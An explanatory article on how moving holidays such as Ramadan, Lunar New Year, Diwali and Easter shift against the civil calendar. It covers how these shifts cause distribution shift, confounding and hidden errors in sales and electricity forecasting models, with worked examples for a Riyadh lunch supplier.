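# Moving religious and lunar holidays and the reliability of deployed forecasting systems

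## How religious and lunar calendars move against the civil year

A moving holiday is a holiday or observance whose date in the civil (Gregorian) calendar changes from year to year. Ramadan, the Lunar New Year, Diwali and Easter are among the largest. Each changes what millions of people buy, eat and burn, and why they travel, which in turn changes the figures that electricity companies, shops, airlines and hospitals try to predict. Many of these organisations use computer models built on a few years of past data, which include each holiday only a few times and on dates that no longer apply.

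A firm in Riyadh that supplies ready-made lunches would sell fewer of them during Ramadan, the Islamic month of fasting, when observant Muslims neither eat nor drink during daylight. In 2025 the month ran from 1 to 29 March, according to Utrecht University's table of the Umm al-Qura calendar, the calculated calendar that Saudi Arabia uses for civil purposes. In 2026 it ran from 18 February to 19 March. If the firm forecast 2026 by copying its 2025 sales date for date, it would expect the dip on 1 to 29 March again, and so make far too many lunches for the first eleven days of the fast and too few for the ten days after it ends.

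### Solar, lunar and lunisolar calendars

The mismatch arises because twelve lunar months are about eleven days shorter than a solar year. A solar year averages 365.2422 days, and the time from one new moon to the next averages 29.53 days, so twelve lunar months last about 354 days. In *The Mathematics of the Chinese Calendar*, Aslaksen classifies the world's calendars by how they handle this difference.

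The civil calendar is solar. It keeps pace with the seasons by adding leap days, and its months do not follow the phases of the Moon.

The Islamic calendar is purely lunar. Its year has twelve lunar months and is not adjusted to match the solar year. The US Naval Observatory's *The Islamic Calendar* sets out a simplified version for non-religious use, in which months of 30 and 29 days alternate and 11 years in every 30 have an extra day. A year thus has 354 or 355 days, with an average of 354.37. This is 10.9 days shorter than the solar year, so an Islamic date falls that much earlier, on average, in each successive civil year and takes between 33 and 34 civil years to move through all the seasons. Ramadan started on 9 December in 1999, on 18 June in 2015 and on 18 February in 2026. A civil year sometimes contains the same holiday twice. Eid al-Fitr, the feast at the end of Ramadan, fell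 on 8 January 2000 and again on 27 December 2000, so an annual sales total for that year includes both.

The Chinese, Hebrew and Hindu calendars are lunisolar. Their months follow the Moon, but an extra month every two or three years stops the year from drifting through the seasons. The lengths of 235 lunar months and 19 solar years differ by only about two hours. Nineteen years of twelve months contain only 228 months, so a lunisolar calendar needs seven extra months in every 19 years. An ordinary year has about 354 days and a leap year, with its thirteenth month, about 384.

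A holiday in a calendar with leap months moves unevenly against the civil year. The Lunar New Year usually falls 10 to 12 days earlier than the year before, but after a leap month it falls 18 to 20 days later. It almost always falls between 21 January and 20 February. In Aslaksen's count for 1645 to 2644, it falls on 21 February only once.

The Hebrew calendar achieves a similar result with fixed arithmetical rules, whereas the Chinese calendar uses calculated positions of the Sun and Moon. Hindu calendars vary by region and also add a leap month, the *adhik maas*. In *Natural Time-Series Analysis and Vedic Hindu Calendar System*, Bokde (2021) gives its frequency as one in every 30 months, though seven in 235 is closer to one in 33. The leap month keeps Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, in October and November.

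Easter is a lunar holiday that churches calculate within a solar calendar. The US Naval Observatory's *The Date of Easter* defines it as the first Sunday after the first "ecclesiastical" full moon on or after 21 March. Church tables set the date of that full moon, which can differ from the astronomical one. Easter always falls between 22 March and 25 April. Anyone can compute the date centuries ahead with a few lines of integer arithmetic, but a forecaster who uses the real Moon instead of the tables will occasionally be badly wrong. In 1962 the astronomical full moon came on 21 March, a few hours after the equinox, which would have put Easter on 25 March. The tables put the full moon on 20 March, one day too early to count, so Easter fell on 22 April. Many Orthodox churches still use the older Julian tables, so Easter in Greece or Romania often falls on a different Sunday from Easter in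 Italy.

### Dates from 2024 to 2027

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadan begins | 11 March | 1 March | 18 February | 8 February |
| Eid al-Fitr | 10 April | 30 March | 20 March | 9 March |
| Lunar New Year | 10 February | 29 January | 17 February | 6 February |
| Diwali | 31 October | 20 October | 8 November | 29 October |
| Easter (Western) | 31 March | 20 April | 5 April | 28 March |

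The Islamic dates come from the calculated Saudi calendar, and the Easter dates come from the Naval Observatory's algorithm. For Diwali, the table lists the main date in India, though some communities celebrate a day later.

Ramadan starts 10 days earlier in 2025, 11 days earlier in 2026 and 10 days earlier in 2027. The Lunar New Year and Diwali each fall earlier in 2025, 19 days later in 2026 and earlier again in 2027. Easter follows neither pattern. It falls 20 days later in 2025, 15 days earlier in 2026 and 8 days earlier in 2027, so it leaves the first quarter of the year in 2025 and returns to it in 2027.

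*When the moons align*, an article in The Jakarta Post (2026), listed the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, Ash Wednesday on the 18th and the start of Ramadan on the 18th or 19th. The blog post *Chinese New Year and Ramadan* (2026) traces the dates of the Lunar New Year and Ramadan to the same new moon, on 17 February. The Lunar New Year falls on the day of a new moon and an Islamic month begins a day or two after one, so the two can fall close together whenever Ramadan starts in late January or February. They will be two days apart in 2027. By 2029 Ramadan will start on 16 January, too early for any Lunar New Year, and the two will not fall close together again for about three decades. Many people in Malaysia and Indonesia keep one holiday and many keep the other, so data from 2026 and 2027 alone give forecasters there little basis for telling the two holidays' effects apart.

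### Why some dates stay uncertain until shortly before

In Islamic tradition, a month begins when someone first sees the thin crescent that follows the new moon. Astronomers can compute the moment of the new moon exactly, but not the moment of that first sighting, according to the US Naval Observatory's *Introduction to Calendars*. Visibility depends on the observer's location and the weather. Communities deal with this in different ways, which van Gent describes in *Between tradition and science*. Turkish Muslims follow a calculated calendar and know their dates years ahead. Some Moroccan Muslims in the Netherlands wait for a sighting in Morocco and learn only that evening whether the fast starts the next day. Saudi Arabia also has a calculated calendar, but its religious authorities check the start and end of Ramadan against reported sightings and sometimes change the date.

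Utrecht University publishes the calculated Saudi dates next to the announced ones. Over the 25 Ramadans from 2001 to 2025, the announced first day differed from the calculated one five times, always by one day. The fast began later than calculated four times and earlier once, in 2006. Eid al-Fitr came a day earlier than calculated three times. The most recent discrepancy in either date was in 2018, so the calculated calendar has lately been a good guide to Saudi practice.

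It is a poorer guide to other countries. On 17 February 2026 Saudi Arabia announced a sighting and began Ramadan on the 18th. Astronomers objected, and Crellin's *Saudi Arabia sets Wednesday start to Ramadan 2026* (2026) quotes one who called the crescent "astronomically impossible to see" that evening anywhere in Asia, Africa or Europe. Most Gulf states used the Saudi date. So did Iraq, Lebanon, Yemen, Somalia and Sudan, according to Ahram Online's *Saudi Arabia, Qatar, UAE announce Wednesday as first day of Ramadan 2026* (2026), while Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Oman, Turkey, Tunisia, Algeria, Libya, Indonesia and Malaysia began on the 19th. Past behaviour would not have reliably predicted these dates, since many of the countries that waited usually follow Riyadh, according to The New Arab's *Why some Sunni states no longer follow Saudi Arabia* (2026). A company using one model and one Ramadan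 start date for the whole region would have been wrong in about half of these countries. A one-day error hardly matters in a monthly sales figure, but it gives an hourly forecast of electricity demand the wrong daily pattern for 24 hours.

The dates for 2027 are also uncertain. Calculations put the first day of Ramadan on 8 February in Tunisia, Algeria, Morocco and Egypt, but allAfrica's *Afrique du Nord* (2026) describes the date as provisional until each country's religious authorities have examined the new moon. The end of Ramadan is separately uncertain because the month can last 29 or 30 days. The Rio Times' *Egypt Expects Ramadan to Start 8 February* (2026) puts Eid al-Fitr in Egypt on 10 March, a day after the calculated Saudi date, if the month lasts 30 days.

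Time zones can split a holiday even when its date is calculated rather than set by sighting the Moon. China calculates its calendar for the meridian 120° East, eight hours ahead of Universal Time, and in 1967 North Vietnam adopted a calendar based on a time zone one hour behind China's. According to Aslaksen, the new moon of the 1968 Lunar New Year came at 16:29 Universal Time on 29 January, which was 23:29 in Hanoi but 00:29 on 30 January in China. North Vietnam celebrated on the 29th and South Vietnam, which kept the traditional calendar, on the 30th.

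Governments decide which days people have off work, and that can matter more for demand than the festival date. In November 2024 China made Lunar New Year's Eve a statutory holiday and lengthened the break to at least eight days, as the Chinese news site gywb.cn (2024) explained. In 2026 the break ran from 15 to 23 February, and the Beijing Municipal Government's *9 Days off in a Row For Upcoming Spring Festival Holiday* (2026) lists Saturday 14 and Saturday 28 February as working days in exchange. Offices and factories ran normally on both Saturdays, so a model that uses only the day of the week will forecast them wrongly. For 2027 the break is 5 to 13 February, with work on Sunday 31 January and Sunday 14 February. The language school CLI dates the official notice to 5 November 2026, so a forecaster planning in October for February knew the date of Lunar New Year but not the days off. Hong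 Kong has its own rules. The second day of the 2027 Lunar New Year falls on a Sunday, and The Standard's *Hong Kong's 2027 public holidays revealed* (2026) reported in May that the government made the fourth day a holiday instead.

### Forecasting terms and error measures

A forecasting model is a rule, usually a computer program, that uses what is known today to predict a number for a later date, such as tomorrow's lunch sales or next month's imports. An analyst or an automatic procedure sets the rule's adjustable quantities so that it closely reproduces a period of past data, called the training window. Many models use only earlier values of the series they forecast. Any other input, such as the temperature or the price of fuel, is a covariate. A holiday can be included as a covariate called a holiday regressor, which measures how much of a period the holiday affects.

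Seasonality is a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, such as every week or every year. *Irregular holidays*, a chapter on seasonal adjustment with the R programming language, shows how moving holidays depart from this pattern. Christmas always falls on the same date, so a model that has learned how December affects shops has also learned the effect of Christmas. Easter is sometimes in March and sometimes in April, so neither month has a stable Easter effect to learn. The Lunar New Year disturbs the seasonal pattern in monthly figures but not in quarterly ones, because it always falls in the first quarter. Ramadan disturbs both, because it eventually passes through every month and every quarter. *Modeling and Model Selection for Moving Holidays*, a US Census Bureau paper, states that models that ignore these effects often forecast less well.

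The general term for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is given in use. The lunch supplier's records showed low sales in the last days of March and ordinary sales in late February, but in 2026 this pattern was reversed.

Two measures of forecast error recur in research on these failures. The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, is the average size of the error as a share of the true value:

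- Day 1: the firm sells 200 lunches after forecasting 180, an error of 20, or 10%.
- Day 2: it sells 50 after forecasting 65, an error of 15, or 30%. The MAPE is (10% + 30%) / 2 = 20%.

Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by actual sales, so the same miss is a larger percentage when sales are low, as they often are during fasts and shutdowns. A forecast of 200 lunches on a fasting day with sales of 50 has an error of 300%, while a forecast of 50 on an ordinary day with sales of 200 has an error of 75%, although both are off by 150 lunches. A high MAPE during a holiday dip therefore partly reflects the low sales.

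The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, avoids percentages. It divides the model's average error by the average error of a very simple forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier, usually measured over the training window:

- The model's average error on the two days is (20 + 15) / 2 = 17.5 lunches.
- Repeating the figure from the same weekday a week earlier gave an average error of 25, so the MASE is 17.5 / 25 = 0.7.

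A MASE below 1 means that the model's average error is smaller than the simple forecast's, but how good a result that is depends on the season chosen. With a season of one year, the simple forecast repeats the sales from the same date a year earlier, as the lunch supplier did, so a model can have a MASE well below 1 and still handle Ramadan badly.

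## What kind of distribution shift a moving holiday causes

A forecasting model captures a relation between its inputs, X, and an outcome, Y. For the lunch supplier in Riyadh, Y is the number of lunches sold in a day, and X might be the month or the previous week's sales. The calendar state, C, describes which holiday period a day falls in, if any, and how far into that period it is. If a model lacks C, a moving holiday makes the relation between X and Y appear to change and later change back. Adding C keeps the relation the same only if the holiday has the same effect each time.

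Researchers use the term concept drift for a change over time in the distribution of data. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, treat it and other distribution shifts as a single problem. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define a concept as the joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. Drift has occurred between times t and u if P_t(X, Y) ≠ P_u(X, Y). Two things can change, separately or together:

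- P(X), the probability of each input. This is covariate drift, or virtual drift.
- P(Y | X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs. This is usually called real drift.

The names for kinds of distribution shift are not standard. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "concept shift" as a term both for a change in P(Y | X) and for any sudden drift.

### How a missing calendar variable looks like drift

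Suppose the firm sells 200 lunches on every ordinary day and 50 on every fasting day, and its model has only the month as an input. Leaving aside weekends and Eid, and using the calculated Saudi dates, the daily averages are:

| | Fasting days in February | Average February day | Fasting days in March | Average March day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0 | 200 | 29 | 60 |
| 2026 | 11 | 141 | 19 | 108 |
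| 2027 | 21 | 88 | 8 | 161 |

Average March sales nearly triple in two years, although customers behave exactly as before on each kind of day. The reason is that the relation between X and Y is an average over calendar states:

P_t(Y | X) = Σ_c P(Y | X, C = c) × P_t(C = c | X)

The first factor is how sales depend on the month for a given kind of day, C, which is constant here. The second is the share of days in the month that are of that kind, which changes every year. A model with C as an input can learn the first factor directly, so the changing shares no longer matter.

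In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) call a related case confounder drift. A confounder is a variable that influences both an input X and the outcome Y. In their medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severe and mild cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery can change even though the treatment works as before. They prove more generally that when only the distribution of the confounder changes, P(Y | X) may change, but the effect of X on Y for a given value of the confounder does not. A model without the confounder cannot separate that effect from the observed link between X and Y.

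Ramadan is a confounder for any model that forecasts from recent sales, because it lowers both the input and the outcome. Suppose the firm forecasts each day by repeating the sales from the same weekday a week earlier:

- In ordinary weeks, 200 is followed by 200.
- In the first week of Ramadan, 200 is followed by 50.
- In the remaining weeks of Ramadan, 50 is followed by 50.
- In the first week afterwards, 50 is followed by 200.

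The forecast fails for a week at the start of Ramadan and for another at the end. A yes-or-no input for Ramadan would not fix this, because the first week needs a different correction from the third. C therefore includes how far into the holiday each day falls.

This kind of drift is recurring, meaning that an earlier distribution comes back after an interval. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, attributed such changes to a "hidden context", a condition that affects the outcome but is not among the inputs. In their example, a program moved work between computers when one was overloaded. It had data only on each machine's queue lengths, but what counted as overloaded also depended on the type of work, and an earlier mix of work could return. They proposed storing old models for reuse when a context returned.

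*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) describes drift as statistical dependence between the data and time. By this definition, including the calendar state C removes all real drift in the holiday case exactly when the target Y is independent of time given the inputs X and C. Knowing the year would then not improve a forecast that already uses X and C.

Not everyone would call this drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (Read and Žliobaitė, 2022) reserves the term for changes that nobody could foresee. It treats hotter weather every summer as part of the concept, and would presumably treat Ramadan the same way. The choice of definition has little practical effect, because a model without the calendar makes the same errors either way.

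### Seasons, fixed holidays and one-off shocks

Several other changes can look similar in a chart of sales but need different remedies.

- **A change in inputs alone.** The lunch firm gains more office customers and loses building sites, but each type of customer orders as before. If customer type is an input, the learned relation still holds.
- **Ordinary seasonality.** Sales fall every August because people go away. The month is a sufficient input.
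- **A fixed-date holiday.** The civil date identifies Christmas, although its weekday changes. Good Friday and Easter Monday are the reverse, with a fixed weekday and a changing date. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) contrasts them with Labour Day on 1 May, which has varying effects on German electricity demand.
- **A one-off shock.** New York's yellow taxis had almost no passengers in the early hours of 27 January 2015, when a blizzard led to travel bans. Baier, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Concept Drifts in Regression Problems*, use it as an example of sudden drift. No calendar could have given the date a year ahead.

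Webb and colleagues also describe "blip drift", in which a different pattern very briefly replaces the usual one, as on Cyber Monday, an online sales day. A one-day festival fits this description. A model that adapts to a blip can lose accuracy afterwards if it doesn't change back. Ramadan lasts long enough to cause a slower version of the same problem, since a model refitted on the latest four weeks would be best adapted to fasting just as the fast ends.

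Moving holidays fit less well into Webb and colleagues' account of which drift is predictable. They count a drift as inherently predictable only if something about it is constant, such as its duration or the interval between occurrences. The intervals between the four Western Easters from 2024 to 2027 are 385, 350 and 357 days, so a program searching past sales for a constant interval would not find one. The dates are still predictable because the church's rule, which is not in the sales data, gives every future date exactly.

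### Is a moving holiday only a missing variable?

There is a simple argument that moving holidays should not be a serious problem for forecasters:

1. Forecasters know the date in advance.
2. The model can take the calendar state as an input.
3. The holiday has the same effect each time, given the other inputs.

If all three premises are true, adding C removes the drift. Each has exceptions, and the third is the weakest.

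The first premise is common in research on electricity demand. *Spatial Weather, Socio-Economic and Political Risks in Probabilistic Load Forecasting* (2024) classes all calendar effects as deterministic because their timing is known in advance. That is true of Easter but only approximately true of Ramadan. A week before the 2026 fast, Khaleej Times' *How winter vs summer Ramadan fasting impacts your health* (2026) still gave two possible first days. A forecaster can prepare a forecast for each possible start, but averaging them would be a mistake for the lunch firm, because the average of 200 and 50 is 125, which is wrong by 75 lunches whichever day the fast starts.

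Whether the second premise holds depends on the software. The neural network that Baier and colleagues built to forecast New York taxi demand used the district, weekday, hour and month, together with demand over the last 24 hours and at the same hour in each of the past four weeks. It had no holiday input. They left out weather and an events calendar to study drift, and accepted that adding them would probably improve the forecasts. They also noted that in many applications nobody can identify or measure the hidden influences. This is a fair defence for many kinds of data but a poor one for holidays, because their dates are in public tables.

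Some systems use only the past values of one series, so their users cannot supply C. Such a system may detect the holiday after a few days of low sales, but it has no such evidence on the first day.

The third premise fails even for holidays that never move. *Efficient mid-term forecasting* notes that a holiday's effect on electricity demand is hard to capture because most holidays come only once a year. In France, where many homes use electric heating, the Christmas dip is harder to see.

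One can defend the argument by treating temperature, the weekday, the law and the number of people who observe the holiday as missing variables too, and a model that included them all might again have a stable relation. But this defense makes the argument much less useful, because almost any drift disappears if one can keep adding variables. A forecaster needs variables whose values are available beforehand and enough past cases to estimate their effects, and each new variable divides the few past occurrences into smaller groups.

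### A summer Ramadan and a winter one

Ramadan is the clearest test of the third premise because it moves through every season, and the length of the daily fast changes with the season. According to an article in The Conversation, a Muslim in London fasts for slightly less than eight hours a day when Ramadan falls in December and for nearly 17 when it falls in June. In Antakya, in southern Turkey, the fast ranges from just under ten hours to just over 14.

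Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott (2015), in *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?*, tested whether longer fasts have larger economic effects. A June fast is longer in Turkey than in Bangladesh, which is nearer the equator, and a December fast is shorter. They used this difference to separate the effect of fasting hours from lasting differences between countries and from events that affected all countries in a given year. Their estimate, based on data from 1950 to 2011 for 29 countries that were at least 75% Muslim, implies that a 10% longer fast lowers that year's growth in output per worker by about 1.2 percentage points. The study measured annual output and could not compare Ramadan with its absence, so it does not give the size of the dip during the month. It is still good evidence that the effect of Ramadan varies.

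Heat also changes baseline electricity demand. Summer electricity use in Saudi Arabia can be double winter use, according to KAPSARC, a Saudi energy research centre. Suppose demand is 100 units in winter and 200 in summer, and a winter Ramadan lowers it by 8 units. A model that learned this as an 8% drop would predict a 16-unit drop for a summer Ramadan, while one that learned it as an 8-unit drop would predict 8 units again. Winter data alone cannot show which prediction is right, or whether both are wrong because people run air conditioners for longer at home.

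Even a single Ramadan's effect on electricity demand can be hard to separate from the effect of the weather. Jordan's grid company reported an 8% drop in consumption after one Ramadan began, according to The Jordan Times' *Electricity usage drops in Ramadan as working hours reduced*. The company attributed the drop to shorter working hours, but mild weather had also contributed. In Bangladesh, mild temperatures kept demand within 15,000 megawatts during another Ramadan, while officials were preparing for more than 18,000 in the summer, according to UNB's *Power supply in Bangladesh faces summer strain despite smooth Ramadan*. A forecaster who attributed either result entirely to Ramadan would underestimate demand during a hot Ramadan.

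Hospitals may face a similar interaction. According to *The effects of Ramadan fasting on the number of renal colic visits*, kidney stones are most common in the warmer months, partly because people lose water through sweat. A summer fast adds 15 or 16 hours without drinking. Some earlier studies found that Ramadan did not increase emergency visits for kidney stones, but *A single day fasting may increase emergency room visits* notes that they had small samples or covered a single year. A single-year study covers Ramadan in only one season, so a finding of no effect may not hold when the month falls in another.

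School terms matter too. Ramadan can alter the morning rush when schools shorten their day, but not in July if they are already closed.

Adding C leaves a second problem, because the Ramadans of 2024 to 2026 all fell between 18 February and 9 April, and data from those years contain no fasting day in high summer. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "expansionary virtual drift" for inputs that move into a range the model has no data for. The model can be wrong about the relation between heat, fasting and demand even if the true relation is stable.

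### Bans, longer breaks and partial observance

Diwali shows how policy can change a holiday's effect. Authorities in Delhi have banned firecrackers in some years and allowed them in others. An air pollution model that includes Diwali but not the ban would face real drift, since the same calendar inputs could lead to different amounts of smoke. Including the ban would only partly help, because pollution depends on how many firecrackers people light, which nobody knows beforehand.

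A government can also lengthen a holiday. China's Lunar New Year break in 2026 lasted nine days, so a model trained on seven-day breaks would have no examples of an eighth or ninth day. If it counted days from the start of the break, it would predict the rush of returning travellers on the sixth and seventh days, when most people may still be away. Counting the days left until work resumes would predict the timing of the rush better. Forecasters know the new length in advance, but not how it will affect how many people travel or how far they go.

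In many cities only some residents observe a given holiday. If 30% of the lunch firm's customers fasted and the others ordered as usual, sales on a fasting day would be 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 200 = 155. A model transferred from Riyadh would predict 50. The correct figure would also change gradually as the population changed.

The effect need not be proportional to the number of people who fast. Most restaurants in Jordan close during the day in Ramadan, which also affects customers who are not fasting. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott found that longer fasts had very little effect on economic growth in countries where Muslims were less than 25% of the population. The estimated effect was about five times as large where they were between 25% and 50%, and larger still where they were more than 50%. It was slightly smaller above 75% than between 50% and 75%, but the estimates are too imprecise to show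 that this difference is real.

### Predicting when and predicting how much

The timing of the shift is therefore largely predictable, but its size is much less so. If the lunch firm copies the 2025 dates into 2026, it mislabels 21 days as fasting or non-fasting. Each day's forecast is then off by 150 lunches, for a total error of 3,150. Using the calculated dates removes this error, though a late announcement that moved the start by one day would add back an error of 150 lunches. If customers then bought 65 lunches on each fasting day instead of the expected 50, the forecast would be off by 450 lunches over the 30 days, even with the correct dates.

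## Why training and test data contain too few holidays

A forecaster needs past occurrences of a holiday to predict how far sales or electricity demand will fall during it, and most datasets contain very few. Hourly electricity readings for 2024 to 2026 fill about 26,300 rows. More than 2,100 of those rows fall in Ramadan, but they come from only three Ramadans.

Longer records also contain few examples of each holiday. In *Rule-based Autoregressive Moving Average Models for Forecasting Load on Special Days*, Arora and Taylor (2018) used nine years of half-hourly French electricity data, which contained nearly 158,000 readings but only nine occurrences of each annual holiday. They supplemented their statistical models with rules based on human judgement. According to *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load Using Rule-based Triple Seasonal Methods* (2014), most forecasting methods left out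 such days, so grid controllers had long relied on their own experience.

### Counting occurrences instead of days

The days of a single Ramadan are not independent pieces of evidence. If a heatwave or a change in working hours makes the drop in demand unusually small one year, it probably does so on most of the 30 days. A simple statistical model separates this shared deviation from ordinary daily variation:

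Y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

Here Y_ij is the holiday's effect on day j of occurrence i, in percentage points of normal demand, and μ is the long-run average effect that the forecaster wants to know. The term a_i is the deviation shared by all days of one occurrence, with variance τ². The term e_ij is the deviation of a single day, with variance σ². The average over n occurrences of m days contains n independent values of a and n × m independent values of e, so its variance is:

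τ²/n + σ²/(n × m)

Take three Ramadans of 30 days, a between-year spread (τ) of 5 points and a daily spread (σ) of 4 points:

- The between-year part is 25 / 3 = 8.33.
- The daily part is 16 / 90 = 0.18.
- The standard error, which is the typical error of the estimate, is √8.51, or about 2.9 points.

An analyst who treated all 90 days as independent would add the two variances to get 41, divide by 90, take the square root and report a standard error of about 0.7 points. That is less than a quarter of the correct figure. The 90 days provide about as much information about μ as five independent days would.

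More frequent readings hardly help, because they reduce only the daily part, which is already small. Six Ramadans would reduce the standard error to 2.1 points, and it would take 26 to reach 1 point. Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula assumes that each year's deviation is independent of the last. Consecutive Ramadans fall in nearly the same season, so they share any effect of that season.

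The forecaster must also use the same few occurrences to estimate how much the effect varies from year to year. If demand fell by 3%, 8% and 13% in three successive Ramadans, the average drop is 8% and the standard deviation is 5 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval for the average is 8 ± 4.3 × 5/√3, which runs from a 20% drop to a 4% rise. At that level, the data do not rule out an average effect of zero, even though demand fell every time.

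A forecast for the next Ramadan is less certain than the estimate of the average across years, because next year will differ from that average. With the same spreads as before, the typical error in forecasting the average over that month is about 5.8 points. Data from an unlimited number of past Ramadans would reduce this error only to about 5.1 points.

### Why more shops or older data may not help

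Companies often have data on many products and branches, but all of them go through the same holiday in the same year. Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate Dynamic Modeling for Bayesian Forecasting of Business Revenue*, had weekly revenue for 100 product categories in nine groups of stores at a large US grocery chain. The resulting 900 series contained more than 90,000 weekly figures but covered only two years. Some categories, such as sugar and sweeteners, had clear Christmas peaks, but the researchers left out holiday terms because two years were not enough to estimate them. They used the first year to choose the model's settings and the second to test it, so the data contained only one Christmas before the test began.

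Adding series for more shops or products reduces the noise particular to each one, but not a deviation common to all of them, such as a snowstorm in Christmas week. The company later found that holiday terms did improve its forecasts for some categories and stores where it had a longer history.

Forecasters also often pool different holidays into one type and estimate a single effect for all of them, which increases the number of occurrences. *Short-term Forecasting of Anomalous Load* points out a drawback of this method, which is that it assumes demand on these days follows a similar pattern and will continue to do so. This may hold for two holidays that both close offices, but Ramadan, which moves meals into the night for a month, is unlikely to fit in a group with one-day closures.

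Older data would also add holiday occurrences, but the relation between inputs and demand may have changed since then. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, note that in many applications only the most recent observations remain relevant. Their example is France in the winter of 2022–2023, when high prices and a campaign to save energy pushed electricity demand about 10% below its historical trend. A shorter training window helps a model keep up with such changes but contains fewer holidays. This is a bigger problem for pretrained models, whose context window may contain no earlier occurrence of a given holiday.

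### Mistaking the holiday for the season

A model trained on one year of data cannot distinguish the effect of Ramadan from the effect of the dates on which it fell. The Riyadh lunch supplier's 2026 forecast, if copied from 2025, would therefore fail on the first 11 days of the fast and the 10 days after it.

The model would still be right on the 19 days from 1 to 19 March 2026. Someone checking the forecasts in mid-March might conclude that it had learned about Ramadan. Ramadan's overlap with its 2025 dates shrinks to eight days in 2027 and disappears in 2028.

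Adding years can make this worse. Suppose the firm, which sells 200 lunches on an ordinary day and 50 on a fasting day, forecasts each date in 2027 by averaging sales on that date in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Leaving aside weekends and Eid, and using the calculated Saudi dates, the result is:

| Dates in 2027 | Earlier years with fasting | Forecast | Actual sales | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–17 February | 0 of 3 | 200 | 50 | 1,500 |
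| 18–28 February | 1 of 3 | 150 | 50 | 1,100 |
| 1–8 March | 2 of 3 | 100 | 50 | 400 |
| 9–10 March | 2 of 3 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| 11–19 March | 3 of 3 | 50 | 200 | 1,350 |
| 20–29 March | 2 of 3 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 30 March–9 April | 1 of 3 | 150 | 200 | 550 |

The three-year average's errors add up to 6,100 lunches. Copying 2026 alone would give an error of 3,150, and forecasting 200 lunches every day, which ignores Ramadan, would give an error of 4,350. The average does worst because it spreads the dip over 51 dates, most of which are ordinary days in 2027.

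### Why adding a Ramadan variable may not separate them

The obvious remedy is to give the model a Ramadan variable as well as the date. With only one year of data, the two are perfectly collinear, meaning that each can be worked out exactly from the other. Let the lunch firm fit this model to 2025:

sales = 200 − a × (date is 1–29 March) − b × (day is in Ramadan)

Any values of *a* and *b* that add up to 150 fit the 2025 sales perfectly, so the 2025 data give no reason to prefer one pair over another. In 2026, the forecast is wrong by *a* lunches on each of the 21 days that are either in Ramadan or between 1 and 29 March, but not both. If the model attributes the whole dip to Ramadan, *a* is zero and so is the error. If it attributes the whole dip to the date, the total error is 3,150 lunches. Some fitting methods penalise large coefficients and would split the effect evenly, for a total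 error of 1,575.

Adding more years of data only slowly weakens the link between Ramadan and the time of year. The table shows the share of the variation in the Ramadan variable that the date or month alone explains, calculated from the Saudi dates. At 100%, the effect of Ramadan is impossible to separate from the effect of the time of year.

| Data | Daily figures, by date | Monthly figures, by month |
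|---|---|---|
| 2026 only | 100% | 100% |
| 2025–2026 | 81% | 90% |
| 2024–2026 | 66% | 87% |

Daily data are better for separating Ramadan from the season, because a model can compare 25 March 2025, a fasting day, with 25 March 2026, an ordinary one. In monthly data, March contains most of the fasting days in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If the month explains 87% of the variation in fasting days, the standard error of the estimated Ramadan effect is about 2.8 times what it would be if Ramadan were unrelated to the month. A model that uses a smooth seasonal curve instead of separate dates is less likely to mistake the Ramadan effect for a seasonal one, but the curve can still dip in March.

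Three years of data also contain little information about Ramadan at other times of the year. The Ramadans of 2024 to 2026 fell on 51 dates, or 14% of the calendar. Each further year adds about 11 dates, so ten years cover roughly a third of the calendar. Covering all of it takes about 32 years, and even then each date has been in Ramadan only two or three times.

Easter and the Lunar New Year each move within a range of about a month in the civil calendar, so the season around them varies less from one occurrence to the next. Models trained on short periods still misplace them. For example, a model that learned the date of the Lunar New Year from 2025 alone would place it 19 days early in 2026.

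### How averages hide holiday errors

Test data are usually scarcer than training data. If a forecaster trains a model on two years and tests it on the third, the test contains one Ramadan, and a good result may be luck. Splitting the days at random does not help much, because some days of each Ramadan end up in the training data and others in the test, so the model is never tested on a new Ramadan. Some test designs avoid this problem, but an overall average can hide poor holiday forecasts under any design.

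Imagine a model with an error of 2% on 355 ordinary days and 12% on 10 special days. Its average error is:

(355 × 2% + 10 × 12%) / 365 = 2.3%

The error on special days is six times the error on ordinary days, yet special days raise the average error by only 0.3 percentage points. The average can therefore mislead a developer choosing between two improvements. Halving the error on special days, from 12% to 6%, would lower the average to 2.11%. Cutting the error on ordinary days from 2% to 1.8% would lower it to 2.08%, so the developer would choose the second improvement and leave the error on special days at 12%.

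The choice of error measure affects how much the errors on special days are hidden. Root mean square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. In this example, RMSE rises from 2% without the special days to 2.8% with them, and those ten days account for half of the total squared error.

*Improving Short-Term Heat Load Forecasts with Calendar and Holiday Data* (2018) illustrates the problem with forecasts of district heating, which pipes hot water to buildings from central plants. The researchers trained models on six years of hourly data from Aarhus, Denmark, and tested them on 2016, using the weather forecasts that operators would have had at the time. Their best model had a MAPE of 6.4%, against 8.3% for the commercial system then used. Adding the dates of public holidays, other observances and school holidays barely changed the annual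 error. It reduced the error on holidays by 1.3 megawatts, or about 5%, but made no difference on non-holiday weekdays.

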